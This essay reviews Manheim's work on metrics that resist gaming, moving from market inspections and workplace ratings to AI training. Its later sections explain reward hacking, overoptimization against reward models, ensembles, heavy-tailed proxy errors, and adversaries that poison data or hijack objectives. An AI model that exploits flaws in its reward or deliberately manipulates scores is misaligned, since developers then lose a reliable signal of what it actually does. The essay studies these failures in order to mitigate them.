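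Many vendors found ways around the inspections. Some hid the hake in coolers, and others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected groups were doing one or the other. On their own, inspections cut sales of fresh hake on open display by about 18 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and "frozen" fish, the estimate fell to 13 points and was no longer significant. So the inspections had a clearer effect on what inspectors could easily see than on the trade the government wanted to stop.

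There is also weak support for Manheim's warning that secrecy decays. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that weekly inspections reduced sales by 16 points and more frequent ones by only 7. They suggest that vendors learned more about the inspectors' habits with each visit. That is plausible, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Their theoretical model also limits the case for unpredictability, because in it an agency with very few inspectors does better in the long run by concentrating them on one market than by spreading them thinly.

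As an alternative to better inspections, the study also tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced sales by about 13 percentage points whether or not the researchers counted hidden and frozen fish, though the estimate that included them was less certain. Vendors who faced only the campaign didn't hide or freeze any hake, presumably because they had no reason to deceive their customers. The government later chose to expand the campaign.

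### Soft metrics

A soft metric, such as a rating by colleagues, rests on human judgment and can capture things that are hard to count. For example, a programmer who writes code quickly but carelessly may finish many tasks, but the colleagues who maintain the code will probably be less impressed. Manheim recommends combining such ratings with numerical metrics. The calculation above supports this. A colleague's opinion and a count of finished tasks are likely to go wrong in different ways, so even a fairly unreliable rating can be worth including.

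Ratings take time away from work, and employees can game them too. They may flatter their raters or put effort into looking busy. If a better rating for one person means a worse one for another, colleagues also have a reason to undermine each other. Manheim writes that peer ratings "will not reward" sloppy work, which seems too confident, since busy colleagues may not look closely enough to notice it.

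### Limiting maximization

The designer can also keep the measure and change what people earn from it. An employer can pay a fixed bonus for reaching a set level instead of paying more for every increase. The economist Herbert Simon called this approach satisficing, or looking for a result that is good enough. Manheim argues that salespeople with a fixed target are less likely to steal credit from each other or pester customers than salespeople whose rewards have no upper limit.

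In the earlier example of extremal failure, where the goal peaks at a score of 5, a fixed bonus for reaching 4 gives nobody a reason to go past the peak. But the designer needs to know roughly where the peak is, and people just short of the target have at least as much reason to cheat as before.

A limit can also become a target. Regulators cap the hours that airline crews may be on duty. Manheim says that once airlines had to log those hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could. He suggests that crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours, though he offers no figures.

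Targets can also be too easy. Manheim's example is a system of emissions credits in which countries that beat their goals could transfer the surplus to places that had missed theirs. There were so many credits that they were worth little, and nobody had a reason to go beyond the target. He thinks a tax on emissions might have worked better, because it rewards reductions at every level.

### The price in fairness and clarity

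Manheim's *Patterns* article has a table of thirteen strategies, including these seven features, that marks how each is likely to affect six of his seven desirable properties. A plus means the strategy helps, a minus means it hurts, and a hash means the effect could go either way. The marks are Manheim's judgments, not measurements. They don't show how large an effect is, so a designer can't add them up to find the best strategy.

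The table has no column for the seventh property, trust, which is unfortunate because several of the features depend on it. Employees who don't know the formula have to trust that one exists and that their manager isn't making it up. If they don't, they may conclude that the rewards are arbitrary and stop trying.

Secrecy, post hoc specification and randomization all weaken the connection between what people do and how they are rewarded. This discourages gaming, but it can also discourage honest effort. It also makes decisions harder to justify to people who did good work and weren't rewarded. Manheim advises publishing the procedure in advance, which helps with the second problem because people can accept a process without knowing its result.

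Exams are probably the most familiar compromise. Students know the subject and the rules in advance but not the questions, which are the same for everyone. An employer who tossed a separate coin for each worker would find it harder to persuade them that the system was fair, because two people could do identical work and receive different pay, even if the scheme treated them equally on average.

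## Applying the advice to AI training objectives

In the acknowledgements of the 2020 version, Manheim writes that his research on interacting AI systems spurred much of his thinking about human systems. But he says little about AI in the body of either that version or the *Patterns* article. He concludes in both that poorly designed metrics "will be exploited", whether managers apply them to employees or engineers build them into machine learning algorithms. He also discusses safety metrics for self-driving cars, but those evaluate a finished system rather than train it.

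Manheim and Garrabrant argue in their 2018 taxonomy that these failures matter more when more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes them "especially critical" for AI. This is a reason to worry more about AI than about employees. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) similarly argue in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* that most approaches to AI center on optimizing a metric, and that overemphasizing metrics leads to gaming and short-term thinking. In the 2022 *Patterns* version, which Manheim cites, they recommend using a slate of metrics, combining it with qualitative accounts, and involving the people most affected. This is close to Manheim's advice on diversification and soft metrics.

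### Failures among several AI systems

Manheim's most detailed work on AI, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes five kinds of failure among systems that affect one another. In accidental steering, several systems together push the world past a point that none would have reached alone. For example, if harm begins at a total of 10, four systems that each add 3 will cause it. Manheim's real example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In coordination failures, systems with compatible goals waste resources by competing. The other three kinds involve an opponent, who may exploit a system's predictable choices, feed it false or selective data, or take control of its objective or the computer it runs on.

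Manheim thinks such failures are in some senses unavoidable, because every system has to act on a simplified model of the world, and the world includes other systems that also act on simplified models. He uses poker to show how quickly the complexity grows. Two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals before anyone bets, and a good player must also work out what each bet reveals and whether it is a bluff.

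This argument shows that some mistakes are inevitable, but not that they will be serious. Manheim writes that many of these failures can be "mitigated, though not eliminated." One remedy he discusses is a quantilizer, which picks at random from its best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. He expects this to help against accidental over-optimization but not against an opponent. He thinks close human oversight is already infeasible for many systems.

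### From workplace metrics to training

People other than Manheim have done most of the work of applying such advice to AI training. Developers often train a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score frequently comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model scores well without doing what the designers wanted.

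Several common training practices resemble the features Manheim recommends, although he doesn't draw these parallels himself.

| Manheim's advice | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Diversification | Several reward models, or several separately scored criteria |
| Limiting maximization | A penalty for drifting from the starting model, or stopping early |
| Secret metrics | Tests that developers keep out of training |
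| Regular review | New human judgments of the trained model's answers |

Some of Manheim's trade-offs matter much less in AI training. Designers can use scores that employees would find unfair or too complicated, because a language model in training won't quit or lose motivation. Fairness still matters to the people who will use the model. Randomization, however, loses most of its value. In the economic model by Ederer and colleagues, tossing a coin between two pay schemes worked only on workers who disliked risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so randomly varying the weights on two criteria gives the same objective, on average, as fixing them at their mean.

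Secrecy also protects a metric less in AI training. The model doesn't need access to the scoring formula, because every update moves it toward whatever scored well. A flaw in the score therefore shapes the model's behavior even if nobody has described it. Developers can avoid this problem with a test they don't use in training, but only partly if they repeatedly pick the version of the model that does best on it.

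The largest difference is optimization pressure. An employee might think of a few ways to inflate a number, while researchers can have a model write tens of thousands of answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score.

### How far to optimize

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this pressure. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against one of these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the answer the proxy scores highest.

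The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues related the gold score to how far the model had drifted from its starting point. They measured drift by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold score under best-of-n sampling is:

gold score = d(α − βd)

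Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they erode. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling therefore limits maximization, because the number of answers needed grows so quickly. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step builds on the last. Its score follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d in the formula.

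Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and those trained on more data were more robust to optimization.

The researchers also interpreted the curve using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. As in the earlier example of selecting candidates, normally distributed noise alone would not make the gold score fall. They therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down for systems that could, which is a greater concern with today's far more capable models.

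Penalizing drift was no better than stopping early, because the gold score at any given amount of drift was about the same with or without the penalty. The researchers thought this result might depend on their settings. So the experiment supports Manheim's advice to limit maximization, but a designer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when to stop.

### Several reward models instead of one

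In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested diversification. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial settings and the sample of text used to train them. They then turned each into five reward models, making 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different starting models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, their top picks differed more than half the time.

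The researchers combined reward models in groups of five and used them to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. They then used a larger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one the language model had produced before any optimization.

| Reward model used | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five from the same starting model | 87.3% |
| Five from different starting models | 90.0% |

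Five reward models trained from different starting models eliminated about a third of the losses, while five trained from the same one eliminated only about a seventh. The earlier calculation on correlated errors predicts this pattern.

During reinforcement learning, the reward models also shared errors that averaging could not remove. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. All five reward models in a group rewarded these changes.

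In the same study, a judge trained on the same human preferences as the reward models found less reward hacking than a separate language model that had never seen those preferences. Holding a test out of training is therefore not enough if the test misses the same flaws as the reward.

Training five models from scratch is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model designed to resist hacking, reviews cheaper methods such as giving one shared model several scoring heads or averaging the parameters of several models. Sharing more of the model saves money, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes the errors more alike.

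Some training methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from people's choices, but they over-optimize too. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for the tendency to favor long answers did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Manheim's warning against patching one loophole at a time seems to apply to these methods too.

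### More human judgments, or newer ones

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer and larger models to find out how much additional preference data helps. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and they recorded the highest gold score it reached.

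That peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the comparisons contained no errors, this formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy and 97 percent for the largest. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the fit suggests. Returns diminish sharply under either formula. If the gain is proportional to the first, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises it by only 40 percent, and doubling the data again adds less than 3 percent.

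Aouad and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a drift of K and M comparisons, the average improvement is at most:

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise the limit. The permitted drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which gives designers a rule for limiting maximization that Manheim's advice lacks. The rule assumes that people's comparisons reveal what the designer wants, and the experiment used a gold model in place of people, so neither covers goals that the judges themselves get wrong.

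Collecting new judgments as the model changes may help more than collecting a larger batch at the start. Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold score increases by βd × log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, the gold score is βd, so four rounds would raise it to about 2.4 times that level. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The extra rounds also leave the regressional part of the gap unchanged. Still, the estimate supports Manheim's advice to keep reviewing a metric, since the new judgments cover the unfamiliar answers on which the old reward model fails.

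### Objectives that leave something out

Two theoretical results seem to undermine the idea of building a less flawed metric. In the first, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can name only some of them in a machine's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can improve the named attributes only by taking resources from the others. They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, it will have driven every unnamed attribute to its minimum.

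Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with scores of 1, 3, 6 and 6 (invented here), for a total of 16, and no score can fall below zero. The machine's objective includes only the first two scores. It can raise them at first by using spare resources, then by lowering diversity and well-being, and the total reaches 20 when all four scores are 5. But it keeps lowering the last two until they are zero and the first two are about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

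The loss has no limit if further conditions hold. Most importantly, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and gains elsewhere must not be able to make up for it indefinitely. The objective must also stay fixed while the machine pursues it as far as possible.

This is a serious problem for diversification. Under these conditions, a designer who names ten of eleven valued attributes can still end up worse off than before, because the machine will sacrifice the eleventh. But Manheim doesn't rely on diversification alone. In the example, stopping at a total of 20 would have avoided the loss, and so would noticing the fall in diversity and changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly making such updates can benefit the person in theory, even if the machine behaves as badly as its current objective allows. Their theorem therefore limits Manheim's position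 without refuting it. It shows that a fixed, incomplete metric is unsafe under unlimited optimization, which is close to his own reason for recommending limits and reviews.

Even a complete list of attributes may not be enough if the objective rewards a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal brings a large reward, M, followed by a long wait. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each moment spent at an intermediate step. If the wait lasts 1,000 moments, a system that pursues the goal averages about M/1,000 per moment, while one that stays at the intermediate step receives fifty times as much and never reaches the goal. Amazon's token ranking made a similar mistake by rewarding a means to better software. Manheim's causal forethought is the right remedy, but the example shows that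 even a small mistake in applying it can lead to failure.

### When a drift penalty fails

The other theoretical threat is rare but enormous scoring errors. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a penalty for drift can fail when a proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A simplified calculation (not theirs) shows why.

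Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t², and that these errors are unrelated to the answer's true quality. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. A model that learns to produce such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average score by at least 100, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.13. If 0.1 percent of its answers instead have errors above a million, its average score rises by at least 1,000 and the KL divergence falls to about 0.02. The model can therefore raise its score without limit while drifting less and less from the original. Its answers are no better than before, because the ones it has learned to favor are only of average quality.

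Normally distributed errors don't allow this. Doubling the size of the targeted error doubles the gain but roughly quadruples the drift, so the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. With heavy-tailed errors, doubling the size adds only a fixed amount to the logarithm that determines the drift.

Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that a small, well-targeted change could greatly alter a model's behavior without much drift. The heavy-tailed case is an extreme version of this, and it is a real objection to using the drift penalty to limit maximization. Manheim's own way of limiting maximization, a fixed reward for reaching a set level, still works in this case. If the designer caps the score at 10, changing 1 percent of the answers can raise the average by at most 0.1, however large the errors are. But like any fixed target, the cap also removes the reward for genuine improvement above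 it.
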